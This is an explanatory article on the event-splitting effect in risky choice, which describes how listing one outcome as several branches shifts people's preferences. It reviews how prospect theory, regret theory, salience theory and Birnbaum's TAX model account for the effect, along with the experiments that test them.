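# The event-splitting effect: how dividing an outcome changes its weight in risky choice

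## What is an event-splitting effect, and what principle does it violate?

An event-splitting effect is a change in people's preferences between gambles that comes from listing one outcome as two or more sub-events, while the prizes and their total probabilities stay the same. Psychologists and economists study it as part of decision under risk, which concerns how people choose when they know the odds. Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*, first reported such effects, and Steven Humphrey confirmed them in 1995. According to Starmer and Sugden, the weight a person gives to an outcome depends on both the number of states of the world (mutually exclusive ways chance can turn out) that produce it and the total probability of those states.

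A gamble is decided by drawing one ticket from a bag of 100 numbered tickets. It pays £8 on tickets 1 to 60 and nothing on the other 40. The same gamble can be written on three lines: £8 on tickets 1 to 30, £8 on tickets 31 to 60, and nothing on tickets 61 to 100. Each ticket still pays the same prize. An event-splitting effect occurs if people choose this gamble over a fixed alternative more often, or less often, when the £8 is listed on two lines instead of one. The prize and the probabilities come from an experiment by Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*.

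In this literature, a gamble is any option that pays stated prizes with stated probabilities. A branch is one listed probability and its prize. Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*, counts branches as the participant sees them, so the £8 gamble has two in its short form and three in its long form. An outcome's decision weight is how much it counts in a person's evaluation of the gamble, which may differ from its probability.

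The event-splitting effect violates coalescing, the principle that merging branches with the same prize, by adding their probabilities, should leave preference unchanged. As Birnbaum points out, a gamble has only one fully merged form but many split ones. The 60 winning tickets could be listed as 30 and 30, as 59 and 1, or as sixty separate lines, and coalescing requires a person to be indifferent among all these versions.

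Splitting can make a gamble either more or less attractive, and the definition covers both. In Birnbaum's TAX model, splitting the branch with the best prize can make a gamble more attractive, while splitting the branch with the worst prize can make it less so. Relisting the blank tickets as 61 to 80 and 81 to 100 could therefore make the £8 gamble less attractive.

### Why the listing should not matter

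Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, values a gamble by averaging the utilities of its prizes:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here each p is a probability, each x is a prize, and u(x) is the utility of that prize to the person choosing. The short listing of the ticket gamble comes to 0.6u(8) + 0.4u(0). The long listing comes to 0.3u(8) + 0.3u(8) + 0.4u(0), which is the same value because the two 0.3u(8) terms add up to 0.6u(8).

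The equality holds for any utility function. A cautious person and a reckless one may disagree about whether to take the gamble, but neither has a reason to care how many lines the £8 is listed on, so ordinary attitudes to risk cannot explain an event-splitting effect. The equality holds because the formula uses the probabilities as multipliers, and the multipliers of two parts add up to the multiplier of the whole, which need not be true of decision weights.

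Experiments mostly observe choices between gambles, so linking the equality to the data requires assuming that preferences are transitive, meaning that if a person ranks one option at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she also ranks the first at least as high as the third. If her preferences are transitive and she is indifferent between the two listings, then whenever she prefers the short listing to a rival gamble, she must also prefer the long listing to that rival. Birnbaum therefore treats event-splitting effects as violations of coalescing, provided that transitivity holds. This condition matters because regret theory, one of the theories under test in this field, allows systematic violations of transitivity.

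People don't always give the same answer when they face the same choice twice, so one participant's switch after a split is weak evidence of an effect. Coalescing implies that a split doesn't change the difference in value between the two gambles. If the noise in people's answers also stays the same, the share choosing each gamble should stay the same, and the evidence for an effect is a shift in that share too large for chance to explain.

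### An assumption that theories seldom state

Many formal theories never mention coalescing, because their notation already imposes it. They define a gamble as a probability distribution, which assigns each prize its total probability. The ticket gamble then assigns 0.6 to £8 and 0.4 to nothing, and the long listing gives the same distribution. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, make this automatic merging explicit and then look for a way to avoid it.

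Dong and Mononen make the two prizes slightly different. Suppose tickets 1 to 30 pay £8 and tickets 31 to 60 pay a penny less. This gamble has three distinct prizes, so its three branches stay separate even when it is written as a probability distribution over prizes. As the difference shrinks towards zero, the payoffs get arbitrarily close to those of the original gamble, but there are still three branches until the difference reaches zero and two of them merge, leaving two. Dong and Mononen value a gamble at its expected utility minus a term that depends only on its probability structure, and that term can jump when the branches merge. Their model still counts an exact split into £8 and £8 as a single branch, so it captures the event-splitting effect only through near-splits.

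If the extra term is a penalty for complexity, their model also differs from Birnbaum's on the direction of the effect. Splitting a branch can then only lower a gamble's value or leave it unchanged, even when the branch that is split has the best prize.

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call the broader principle invariance, which requires that different descriptions of the same choice problem lead to the same preference. They describe it as "so basic that it is tacitly assumed" in the way theorists characterise options. Coalescing is a special case of invariance, which can also fail when nothing has been merged or divided. In their example of two treatments for lung cancer, 18% of respondents favoured radiation over surgery when the statistics were presented as survival rates, compared with 44% when the same statistics were presented as death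 rates.

Luce (1990), in *Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments*, was more suspicious of the habit. He observed that economists had grown so used to treating money gambles as random variables that they built the assumption into the domain of their theories. Luce counted indifference between formally equivalent gambles among four principles of rationality that underlie subjective expected utility, which extends expected utility to events without known probabilities. He judged this principle the least plausible and least studied of the four, with very little data for or against it. Starmer and Sugden's experiment appeared three years later. *Coalescing, Event Commutativity, and Theories of Utility* has since made the assumption explicit. It defines coalescing as forming the union of events that have the same consequence and examines which theories of utility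 satisfy it.

### How prospect theory removes the split

Tversky and Kahneman describe two ways a decision maker could satisfy invariance. One is to convert every description of a gamble into a single standard form before evaluating it. The other is to evaluate gambles linearly in probability and money, so that the form makes no difference. Expected utility is linear in probability, so splitting an outcome doesn't change a gamble's value, even without the conversion. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people actually choose, is not linear in probability, so it needs the conversion.

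The theory has two phases, editing and evaluation. In the evaluation phase, a gamble that pays x with probability p, pays y with probability q and otherwise leaves things as they are has the value

π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

The value function v measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually the person's present position, with v(0) = 0. The weighting function π turns each stated probability into a decision weight. On the short listing, the ticket gamble is worth π(0.6)v(8). If a person weighted the lines of the long listing one by one, the gamble would be worth π(0.3)v(8) + π(0.3)v(8). These values are equal only if π(0.3) + π(0.3) = π(0.6), which the theory does not guarantee.

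Suppose that π(0.3) is 0.32 and π(0.6) is 0.47. The £8 prize would then have a weight of 0.47 when listed on one line and 0.64 when split across two, so splitting it would make the gamble more attractive even though the tickets had not changed. Weighting is subadditive when, as here, the weights of two parts of an event add up to more than the weight of the whole.

The editing phase prevents this. One of its operations, combination, merges branches with identical prizes before evaluation begins. In an example from EconPort's *The editing and evaluation phases*, a 25% chance of 200 and another 25% chance of 200 become a 50% chance of 200. Combination likewise turns the 30 and 30 tickets back into 60, so the weighting function applies only to 0.6. Humphrey observes that combination rules the effect out, however subadditive the weights are.

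Combination is a claim about what people do mentally, and it could be false. Kahneman, quoted by Birnbaum, later recalled the assumption that most decision makers "will spontaneously transform" the split gamble into the merged one. *Gain–loss separability and coalescing in risky decision making* (2007) therefore says that whether original prospect theory satisfies coalescing depends on which editing rules one assumes. Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 revision, satisfies coalescing with or without editing.

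Tversky and Kahneman published a pair of problems in 1986 in which merging branches changed people's choices. Each option was a box of marbles, and the colour drawn determined the gain or loss. In one version, the two boxes had the same percentages of the same five colours, and one box's result was at least as good as the other's for every colour. All 88 respondents chose that box. In the other version, they merged colours that had the same result within a box, so that a 6% and a 1% chance of winning $45 became a 7% chance in the better box, and a 1% and a 2% chance of losing $15 became a 3% chance in the worse one. Of the 124 respondents to this version, 58% chose the worse box.

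That is a large failure of invariance, but a poor test of whether people combine branches. Merging the colours also removed the line-by-line match that had made the better box easy to spot, and Tversky and Kahneman held that people combine branches only when they have not already noticed that one option is plainly inferior. They did find the choices consistent with subadditive weights.

### Splitting a branch and splitting a column

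Many experiments on the effect use a matrix display, a table with one column per state of the world and one row per gamble. Suppose the rival to the £8 gamble pays £12 on tickets 61 to 100 and nothing on the rest. Two columns are enough to show the choice, one for tickets 1 to 60 and one for tickets 61 to 100. An experimenter who wants to split the £8 divides the left-hand column:

| | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
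|---|---|---|---|
| £8 gamble | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| Rival | £0 | £0 | £12 |

The £8 now appears twice, but so does the other gamble's £0. If more people choose the £8 gamble after the split, they may be giving more weight to its prize, or they may dislike seeing "£0" twice in the other gamble. Both reactions would make the £8 gamble more popular, so we cannot separate them using the total shift alone.

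Humphrey took the second possibility seriously. Prospect theory normally assigns a value of zero to winning nothing, so repeating that outcome should have no effect. If people instead regard winning nothing as a kind of loss, the repeated zero could cause much or even most of the event-splitting effect. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, define the effect as a change in the value of one gamble relative to the other, because dividing a state changes how people evaluate both.

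Columns can also be split in experiments that aren't about splitting. Humphrey describes earlier experiments that set the £8 gamble against one paying £18 on tickets 1 to 30. Because the £18 stops at ticket 30, the matrix has a column boundary there, which divides the £8 between two columns. When the alternative is a certain £4, no boundary is needed and the £8 occupies one column. The same gamble was therefore split in one choice and whole in another only because the alternative changed.

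The problem is worse when researchers intend to vary something else. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, examine experiments that changed which outcomes of two gambles occur together. In one design, the change required an extra column, which repeated the riskier gamble's high payoff and the safer gamble's low payoff. If people then chose the riskier gamble more often, the cause could be the new pairing, either repetition, or some combination of these.

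Describing each gamble separately avoids part of the difficulty. Birnbaum's participants saw a list of branches for each gamble, a format in which an experimenter can split a branch in one list without changing the other. Humphrey's 1998 experiment gave each gamble its own horizontal strip of ticket numbers, so he could show £8 twice while showing the zero outcome of the £18 gamble once.

### Weights are not beliefs

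Event-splitting effects resemble a well-known finding about probability judgment. When people estimate the chances of the separate parts of an event, their estimates often add up to more than their estimate for the whole event. Psychologists call these judgments subadditive too, which can cause confusion. These judgments are beliefs about a probability the person does not know, and a more detailed description brings to mind possibilities that a short one leaves out.

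Participants in the ticket gamble do not have to estimate the chance of winning £8, which is given as 30 in 100 plus 30 in 100. A participant can report the total correctly and still choose as if the prize mattered more when listed on two lines than on one. Tversky and Kahneman insist that a decision weight depends on probability but "is not a probability". Humphrey calls the same quantity a "subjective probability assessment", which obscures this distinction, because a person with subadditive weights need not believe that the bag holds more than 60 winning tickets.

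Outside the laboratory, the two effects can occur together. Guhling and Römeis give the example of a bicycle insurance offer that divides theft into several categories, none of which the customer can insure against separately. Such an offer need not state any probabilities. If customers buy more policies when they see the longer list, they may have come to think theft is more likely, or they may give it more weight without thinking it any more likely.

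## How was the effect found, and which earlier findings did it call into question?

Researchers identified the event-splitting effect while checking the evidence for regret theory. David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed this theory in 1982, on the idea that people compare what a choice brings them with what the other option would have brought. In the version that Humphrey sets out, a function Φ(x, y) measures the net advantage a person anticipates from receiving x when the rejected gamble would have paid y. She chooses gamble A over gamble B if

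p₁Φ(a₁, b₁) + p₂Φ(a₂, b₂) + … + pₙΦ(aₙ, bₙ) > 0

where a and b are the payoffs of the two gambles in each state of the world. Swapping x and y reverses the sign of Φ. If Φ(x, y) is simply u(x) − u(y), the rule reduces to expected utility. The new predictions come from an assumption called regret aversion, under which Φ(x, z) is greater than Φ(x, y) + Φ(y, z) whenever x > y > z. One large gap between payoffs then matters more than two smaller gaps that add up to it.

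Regret theory's formula compares the payoffs of two gambles state by state, so the theory predicts that preferences can change when different payoffs are paired in the same state, even if each gamble's prizes and probabilities stay the same. These changes are called juxtaposition effects.

### Two causes in one matrix

Take the £8 gamble and its £12 rival again. Both are worth £4.80 on average, and they never win together when the rival pays on tickets 61 to 100:

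| | Tickets 1–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|
| £8 gamble | £8 | £0 |
| Rival | £0 | £12 |

Now move the £12 to tickets 1 to 40:

| | Tickets 1–40 | Tickets 41–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 gamble | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| Rival | £12 | £0 | £0 |

Suppose Φ is the square of the gap between the payoffs, with a minus sign when the person has the smaller one. In the two-column matrix, the £8 gamble scores 0.6 × 64 − 0.4 × 144 = −19.2, so she chooses the rival. In the three-column matrix, it scores 0.2 × 64 − 0.4 × 16 = 6.4, so she chooses the £8 gamble. Her choice changes because £12 is no longer paired with nothing, which was the main source of regret.

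But the move also changed the number of columns. The £8 now appears twice, as does the other gamble's £0. Someone who never feels regret but gives more weight to a payoff she sees more often would also shift towards the £8 gamble. An experimenter who compared only these two matrices could not tell her from a regret-averse person.

A third matrix separates the two causes. It keeps the £12 on tickets 61 to 100 but divides the left-hand column at ticket 40:

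| | Tickets 1–40 | Tickets 41–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 gamble | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| Rival | £0 | £0 | £12 |

This matrix splits a column of the two-column matrix without changing the alignment. The overlapping matrix changes the alignment but keeps the same number of columns and the same displayed probabilities for each payoff as this one.

### The 1993 test and its repetition

Early results had favoured regret theory. Starmer and Sugden (1989) studied the common ratio effect, which Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, illustrates with two choices. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This switch violates expected utility theory, because the second pair of winning probabilities is the first pair divided by four. Several theories explain the switch by how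 people respond to probabilities, whereas regret theory explains it by changes in alignment. Starmer and Sugden varied probabilities and alignment separately, with real gains and losses, and found that alignment shifted choices in the direction regret theory predicts.

In a 1993 experiment, Starmer and Sugden measured the influence of alignment and splitting separately to test whether splitting explained apparent juxtaposition effects. They concluded that the juxtaposition effects in previous experiments were largely event-splitting effects. According to Loewenfeld and Zheng, the juxtaposition effects that remained after controlling for splitting were considerably weaker and not statistically significant. This is strong evidence against the earlier estimates, but the experiment could have missed a small effect of alignment.

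In 1995, Humphrey again separated juxtaposition effects from splitting effects, under both complete and incomplete information. In both conditions, he found that juxtaposition effects were largely due to splitting. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on telling people the exact odds. It is weaker evidence that the same mental process operates in both conditions, because people who lack full information might also revise their beliefs when they see an event listed twice.

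### Cycles that splitting does not explain

Regret theory also predicts cycles of choice. Take the gamble that pays £18 on tickets 1 to 30, the £8 gamble and a certain £4. A person might choose the £8 gamble over the £18 gamble, the certain £4 over the £8 gamble, and the £18 gamble over the certain £4. These choices violate transitivity. Adding up the net advantages in the three choices, state by state, gives

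0.3[Φ(18, 4) − Φ(18, 8) − Φ(8, 4)] + 0.3[Φ(8, 0) − Φ(8, 4) − Φ(4, 0)]

The terms for tickets 61 to 100 cancel. Regret aversion makes both brackets positive, which allows this cycle and rules out the reverse one. If people were merely careless, both cycles should be about equally common.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had found the predicted imbalance in experiments published in 1989 and 1991. But their matrices split the £8 outcome when the £8 gamble was compared with the £18 gamble, and not when it was compared with the certain £4. If splitting an outcome gives it more weight, the £8 gamble looks better in the first comparison than in the second, which pushes people towards the same cycle that regret theory predicts.

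Starmer and Sugden tested for the cycles again, using matrices that showed each payoff equally often in every choice. For these payoffs, Humphrey reports that the predicted cycle barely declined, from 12.2% of participants to 11.1%, while the reverse cycle rose from 2.2% to 3.3%. Starmer and Sugden concluded that splitting was not responsible for the cycles. When they drew each gamble as a separate strip of tickets, cycles became less frequent for some payoffs and disappeared for others. They attributed this to framing. David Harless had argued in 1992 that regret has less influence when a display makes it harder to compare two gambles ticket by ticket.

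Humphrey doubted the first of these conclusions, because different groups of people had seen the different displays. One choice was identical in the original and the corrected matrices, yet the group with the corrected matrices took the £8 gamble significantly less often. If that group was more cautious, its caution could have hidden an influence of splitting. In his own experiment, therefore, all 80 participants faced every version. He used strips throughout, with each zero payoff shown only once to rule out an aversion to repeated zeros. The table gives the share of participants who made the cycle regret theory predicts:

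| Prizes of the three gambles | Middle prize split in one choice only | Middle prize split in both choices | No prize split |
|---|---|---|---|
| £18, £8, £4 | 13.8% | 16.3% | 8.8% |
| £31.50, £14, £7 | 17.5% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| £32, £15, £12.50 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

The imbalance remained in the last two columns, where it would have disappeared if splitting alone produced the cycles. The reverse cycle did not exceed 2.5% in any cell, and the imbalance was statistically significant in eight of the nine. It also persisted when Humphrey repeated two of the sets of choices, and raising the prizes by about 75% hardly reduced it. The third row contains no certain payoff, so a special attraction to certainty cannot be the whole explanation either.

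Splitting may still have contributed to the higher rates at the start of the second and third rows. Humphrey tested for this directly by comparing answers to the same choice in different listings. Only 2 of 21 comparisons showed a significant event-splitting effect, and chance would produce about one at the 5% level. In one of the two, 18 people switched in the predicted direction and 3 in the other, a result too strong to dismiss easily.

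Humphrey judged that regret theory combined with framing explained the data best, but the fit was loose. He scored each layout for how hard it made ticket-by-ticket comparison, and the scores matched the frequency of cycles well only for the £18, £8 and £4 gambles. The one significant difference between cells, the fall from 17.5% to 7.5% in the third row, went against the framing account. Humphrey also questioned whether people were really anticipating regret, since they would seldom learn what the rejected gamble would have paid. He suspected that the single zeros explained the weak splitting effects, and returned to this possibility in *Are Event-Splitting Effects Actually Boundary Effects?* (2001).

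### Salience theory inherits the problem

Salience theory, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer published in 2012, also compares gambles state by state. Its premise is that people attend most to the states in which the payoffs differ strikingly. A wider contrast makes a state more salient, and a given difference stands out more at low payoffs than at high ones. The theory ranks the states from most to least salient and gives state s the decision weight

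pₛδ^kₛ / (p₁δ^k₁ + … + pₙδ^kₙ)

Here k is the state's salience rank, with 1 for the most salient, and δ is greater than 0 and at most 1. When δ = 1, the weights equal the probabilities. Lower values of δ shift weight towards the more salient states.

For the tickets, the theory makes the same prediction as regret theory. When the gambles never win together, the most salient contrast is between £12 and nothing, which favours the £12 gamble. When the winning tickets overlap, the most salient contrast is between £8 and nothing, which favours the £8 gamble. Merely splitting a column should have no effect, because both halves contain the same payoffs and so have the same rank, and their weights add up to the original column's weight.

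Several experiments seemed to confirm that alignment matters as salience theory predicts. Loewenfeld and Zheng noticed that these experiments, like older ones, had not controlled for event splitting. They tested whether splitting could explain the results with 296 undergraduates in Beijing. One group of 149 saw displays like those in the earlier experiments, and the other 147 students saw displays that controlled for splitting.

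One part of their experiment concerned the Allais paradox, which involves two choices. The first is between 120 for certain and a gamble that pays 125 with a 33% chance, 120 with a 66% chance and otherwise nothing. The second replaces the 66% chance of 120 with a 66% chance of nothing in both options, leaving a 34% chance of 120 against a 33% chance of 125. Expected utility theory requires the same preference in both cases, because the replaced part was common to both options. But numerous studies, reviewed by Starmer, have found that people tend to take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second.

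Salience theory predicts that this switch depends on how the gambles' payoffs line up across states. If the remaining gambles are independent, the riskier one pays 125 in one state where the safer one pays nothing, and this striking contrast draws people to the riskier gamble. If the winning states overlap as far as possible, that state doesn't exist and the paradox should disappear. But the independent version needs a fourth column, which repeats the 125 and the safer gamble's zero, so splitting also favours the riskier gamble.

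Using a different display in one condition didn't solve this problem. In a 2022 study, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto sometimes listed independent gambles separately, showing each payoff once, but kept the matrix for overlapping gambles. The matrix showed the safer gamble's high payoff twice and the riskier gamble's low payoff twice, which again gave people a reason to choose the riskier gamble more often under independence.

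Loewenfeld and Zheng's controlled display always had five columns with the same probabilities. The table shows their estimates, in percentage points, of how much making the gambles independent raised the share of Allais-type choices, after subtracting people who switched the opposite way.

| High, middle and low payoff | Alignment alone | Additional change from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 120, 0 | +11 | +35 |
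| 95, 76, 5 | −1 | +26 |
| 145, 104, 22 | −14 | +42 |
| All three together | −1 | +34 |

Splitting had a large influence for every set of payoffs. The average effect of alignment was near zero, but it combined an increase of 11 points in the first row with a decrease of 14 in the third. Both were statistically significant, and only the increase fits salience theory. Alignment may well have mattered, then, but not in a consistent direction. Loewenfeld and Zheng had planned to analyse only the pooled data and separated the sets after seeing how much they differed, which is a reason to treat the individual rows with some caution. The division into two causes also assumes that their influences add up, but even with these limitations, an average splitting effect of 34 points is hard to dismiss.

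### A disputed test with skewed gambles

The evidence is less clear for choices between gambles with the same average payoff and variance but opposite skewness. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster used such pairs in an experiment for *Salience and Skewness Preferences*, where they argued that people's taste for unlikely but outstanding payoffs depends on the alternative gamble. In one pair, the left-skewed gamble pays 135 with a 64% chance and 60 otherwise, while the right-skewed gamble pays 81 with a 64% chance and 156 otherwise.

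Salience theory predicts that more people will choose the right-skewed gamble when its high payoff coincides with the other gamble's low payoff. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster found this among 192 participants. For the more symmetric pairs, such as this one, the opposed alignment produced a net shift of about 13 percentage points towards the right-skewed gamble. But splitting could have produced the same shift, because the opposed alignment takes two columns and the matching alignment takes three. With three columns, the left-skewed gamble's high payoff (135) and the right-skewed gamble's low payoff (81) both appear twice, which would make the left-skewed gamble look better.

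Loewenfeld and Zheng followed the original design closely and got the reverse result. In the group that saw two columns for one alignment and three for the other, 42% chose the right-skewed gamble under the opposed alignment and 56% under the matching one. When both alignments had three columns, the shares were 51% and 53%, which did not differ significantly.

They attribute the reversal to splitting because the reversal vanished when they held the number of columns constant. If so, repeating the left-skewed gamble's high payoff unexpectedly made people choose that gamble less. This part of their experiment counts against salience theory's prediction, but it also fits poorly with the idea that repeating a payoff simply adds to its weight.

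Christoph Ostermair tested the same question independently. His preregistration, *Investigating the empirical validity of salience theory while controlling for display format effects* (2021), describes plans for two online experiments with 130 people in each. One would repeat the skewness choices and add six problems that also split the columns of the opposed alignment. In the other, each gamble would have three different payoffs in three equally likely states, such as 10, 4 and 0 against 8, 6 and 0. This design avoided the confound because he could realign the payoffs without adding a column. He also planned versions, for gains and for losses, in which splitting would work against salience theory's prediction.

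According to Loewenfeld and Zheng, Ostermair reproduced the original skewness result. When he controlled for event-splitting, he found significant juxtaposition effects, but they contradicted both salience theory and regret theory. Guhling and Römeis cite his study, published in the *Journal of Economic Psychology* in 2025, alongside Loewenfeld and Zheng's as evidence that event-splitting confounds tests of salience theory. In a separate 2022 paper on the Allais paradox, he found that event-splitting effects persist when people have to judge the probabilities for themselves.

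After an exchange with Loewenfeld and Zheng, the salience theorists Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster repeated their own experiment in 2021 and again found the original pattern. When they controlled for splitting, however, they found no consistent juxtaposition effect. Three teams thus got somewhat different results from similar designs. Loewenfeld and Zheng could not trace their own failure to any one difference, but they list several: Chinese rather than German students, 35 choices rather than 12, a random order of columns, and probabilities shown on the screen. They suggest that behaviour in these choices may be noisy or sensitive to small details. Once splitting was controlled for, none of the three teams found the juxtaposition effect that salience theory predicts.

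Salience theorists have also tried to extend the theory to cover splitting. In *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance as salience effects*, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster accept that the standard version cannot explain how splitting influences choices, and they propose a version that predicts it. Event-splitting effects would then no longer count against the theory. But the revision would not restore the evidence for juxtaposition effects, because an experiment that changes alignment and columns together still can't show which change affected people's choices.

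Other support for salience theory doesn't depend on rearranging a matrix. In *Testing for Salience Effects in Choices under Risk*, Nielsen, Sebald and Sorensen (2025) asked people to divide their wealth between a risky and a safe investment. They varied an apparent payoff ratio while keeping the economic consequences equivalent. Their results support the theory's idea that striking payoffs attract attention, but don't settle whether people care which payoffs of two gambles occur together.

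## Can prospect theory explain the effect, or is a configural-weight model needed?

If splitting affects people's choices more than regret or salience does, a theory of risky choice has to explain why a prize counts for more when it appears on more branches. The original version of prospect theory can predict this effect only if people skip combination, the step that merges branches with the same prize, and cumulative prospect theory cannot predict it at all.

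### Separate weights and cumulative weights

In 1992 Chris Starmer named the alternative to combination "post-combination". As Humphrey defines it, people apply the weighting function to each branch separately, even when two branches give the same prize. If the weights are subadditive, splitting the £8 outcome makes the ticket gamble more attractive. In 1998 Humphrey called this the prevailing explanation of the effect.

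Without the editing phase, the weights can add up to far more than one. If π(0.01) is 0.05 and money is valued at its face value, a gamble with a hundred slightly different prizes between $8 and $9, each with a 1% chance, would be worth more than $40. The theory then predicts that people would prefer this gamble to $10 for certain. Combination would not prevent this, because no two prizes are the same. Birnbaum notes that behavioural scientists resisted unedited prospect theory because few people would make such choices.

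Cumulative prospect theory removes the problem by ranking the prizes. For gains, a branch's weight is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing strictly better). To apply this to a split prize, put either £8 branch first. It gets w(0.3), the other gets w(0.6) − w(0.3), and together they get

w(0.3) + [w(0.6) − w(0.3)] = w(0.6)

The two w(0.3) terms cancel, and the same cancellation happens with any number of branches and any weighting function, so no choice of parameters can make cumulative prospect theory produce an event-splitting effect. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, prove this for the whole family of rank-dependent theories, including cumulative prospect theory. For example, with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 20% chance of $100 has a weight of 0.261 on one branch. On two equal branches, the weights are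 0.186 and 0.075, which add up to the same 0.261.

### Averaging over the branches

Another family of theories lets the number of branches matter but keeps the weights adding up to one. In prospective reference theory, which W. Kip Viscusi proposed in 1989, a branch with probability p in a gamble with n branches has the weight

λp + (1 − λ)/n

where λ lies between 0 and 1. On this account, people mix the stated probability with a starting assumption that all the branches are equally likely. The £8 prize has a weight of 0.6λ + (1 − λ)/2 on one branch and 0.6λ + 2(1 − λ)/3 on two. If the blank tickets take up two branches instead, the weight of the £8 falls to 0.6λ + (1 − λ)/3.

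Birnbaum's TAX model is also an average, but in TAX a branch's weight depends on its rank as well. Each branch starts with the weight t(p) = p^0.7, which is subadditive, and better branches then pass some of their weight down to worse ones. With three branches whose prizes run from x₁, the best, to x₃, the worst, each branch gives a quarter of its starting weight to every branch below it:

w₁ = t₁ − t₁/4 − t₁/4

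w₂ = t₂ + t₁/4 − t₂/4

w₃ = t₃ + t₁/4 + t₂/4

The value of the gamble is (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃) / (t₁ + t₂ + t₃), with u(x) = x for modest sums. For n branches, the share transferred from a better branch to a worse one is δ/(n + 1), and Birnbaum sets δ at 1. Birnbaum's 2004 paper uses a positive δ for this transfer, while Birnbaum and Navarrete write the same transfer as δ = −1.

With these settings, the ticket gamble is worth £3.04. Splitting the £8 tickets into two groups of 30 raises that to £3.72. Splitting the blanks into two groups of 20 instead lowers it from £3.04 to £2.08.

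Suppose that the 40 blank tickets pay £1 each. If people weight branches separately and subadditively, listing the £1 twice makes the gamble more attractive, as splitting any positive prize would. In TAX, the same split lowers the gamble's value from £3.66 to £2.82, because the lowest branches gain weight and the £8 loses it. Prospective reference theory also predicts a fall. If splitting the lowest prize made the gamble less attractive, that would therefore be evidence that people average the prizes, but it would not show that a prize's rank affects its weight.

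There is less evidence on this point than on splitting in general, because many experiments split both gambles at once. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* (Weber, 2007) describes an experiment in which Birnbaum split only one gamble at a time. Splitting the top prize of the safer gamble eliminated the Allais paradox, but splitting the lowest prize of the riskier gamble did not. The second split may still have weakened the paradox, as TAX predicts, but this is not strong support for the model.

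Ulrich Schmidt and Christian Seidl's 2014 study of the common ratio effect gives TAX more support. In one example of the effect, people choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, but a first draw gives them only a 25% chance of receiving the option they chose. The riskier option then has a 20% chance of $4,000, a 5% chance of nothing and a separate 75% chance of nothing. The usual version of the problem merges the last two into an 80% chance of nothing. People might switch to the riskier option because of the extra draw, the multiplied probabilities or the merging. Schmidt and Seidl found systematic violations of coalescing, while the other two principles held.

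Under separate weighting, merging two chances of winning nothing should not change a gamble's value, because v(0) = 0. In TAX and prospective reference theory, merging them makes the riskier gamble more attractive. Humphrey's suggestion that people dislike seeing a zero twice would also explain this result, so the test would be cleaner if the lowest prize were above zero.

### An inferior gamble that most people choose

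Birnbaum used a configural-weight model to design choices in which branch splitting should lead people to an objectively worse gamble. One gamble stochastically dominates another if its chance of reaching any given prize level is never lower and is sometimes higher. Start with a 95% chance of $99 and a 5% chance of $6. Splitting off part of the $6 branch and raising its prize to $8 makes the gamble better. Splitting off part of the $99 branch and lowering its prize to $91 makes it worse. The results are:

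| | Best branch | Middle branch | Lowest branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better gamble | 95% chance of $99 | 3% chance of $8 | 2% chance of $6 |
| Worse gamble | 92% chance of $99 | 3% chance of $91 | 5% chance of $6 |

Any theory that satisfies coalescing and transitivity, and in which raising a prize always improves a gamble, must rank the better gamble first. But 73 of Birnbaum and Navarrete's 100 undergraduates chose the worse one. On average, the participants offered $11.44 to receive the worse gamble instead of the better one. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because they chose the inferior gamble only about 4% of the time when two gambles differed only in that one had a higher prize or a higher chance of the better prize. Birnbaum had predicted this result in print in 1997, before anyone ran the test.

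TAX gives the worse gamble a value of about $66.2 and the better one a value of about $46.8. Most of the gap comes from the middle branch, which pays $91 in the worse gamble and $8 in the better one. This branch has only a 3% chance, but it receives about 26% of the total weight in the worse gamble and 27% in the better one, mostly transferred from the branch above it.

Splitting both gambles again, into branches of 92%, 3%, 3% and 2%, should undo the mistake. The better gamble then pays $99, $99, $8 and $6, and the worse one pays $99, $91, $6 and $6. Each branch now passes one fifth of its weight to every branch below it. Because the probabilities match, the two gambles have identical weights, and the better gamble pays at least as much on every branch. TAX therefore values it higher, at about $55.1 against $53.0.

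Birnbaum's 2004 study tested two similar pairs of gambles in merged and split forms. The study included four experiments with 3,440 participants and 12 combinations of display and framing. On average, participants chose the worse gamble 64.3% of the time in the merged form and 12.2% in the split form. Splitting had a statistically significant effect for both pairs in every condition.

This is strong evidence against cumulative prospect theory, which predicts the better gamble in both forms, and against the idea that people routinely combine branches. It is much weaker evidence for TAX in particular, because separate weighting and prospective reference theory can also give a 3% branch far more weight than its probability. Both also favour the better gamble once the branches match.

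### Dividing the Allais paradox in two

Experimenters can distinguish these theories by testing branch independence, which shows whether rank matters. Under branch independence, if two gambles share a branch with the same probability and prize, changing that shared prize does not change which gamble people prefer. Separate weighting and prospective reference theory both imply branch independence, because the shared branch adds the same amount to each gamble. TAX and cumulative prospect theory allow violations, but with their usual parameters they predict them in opposite directions.

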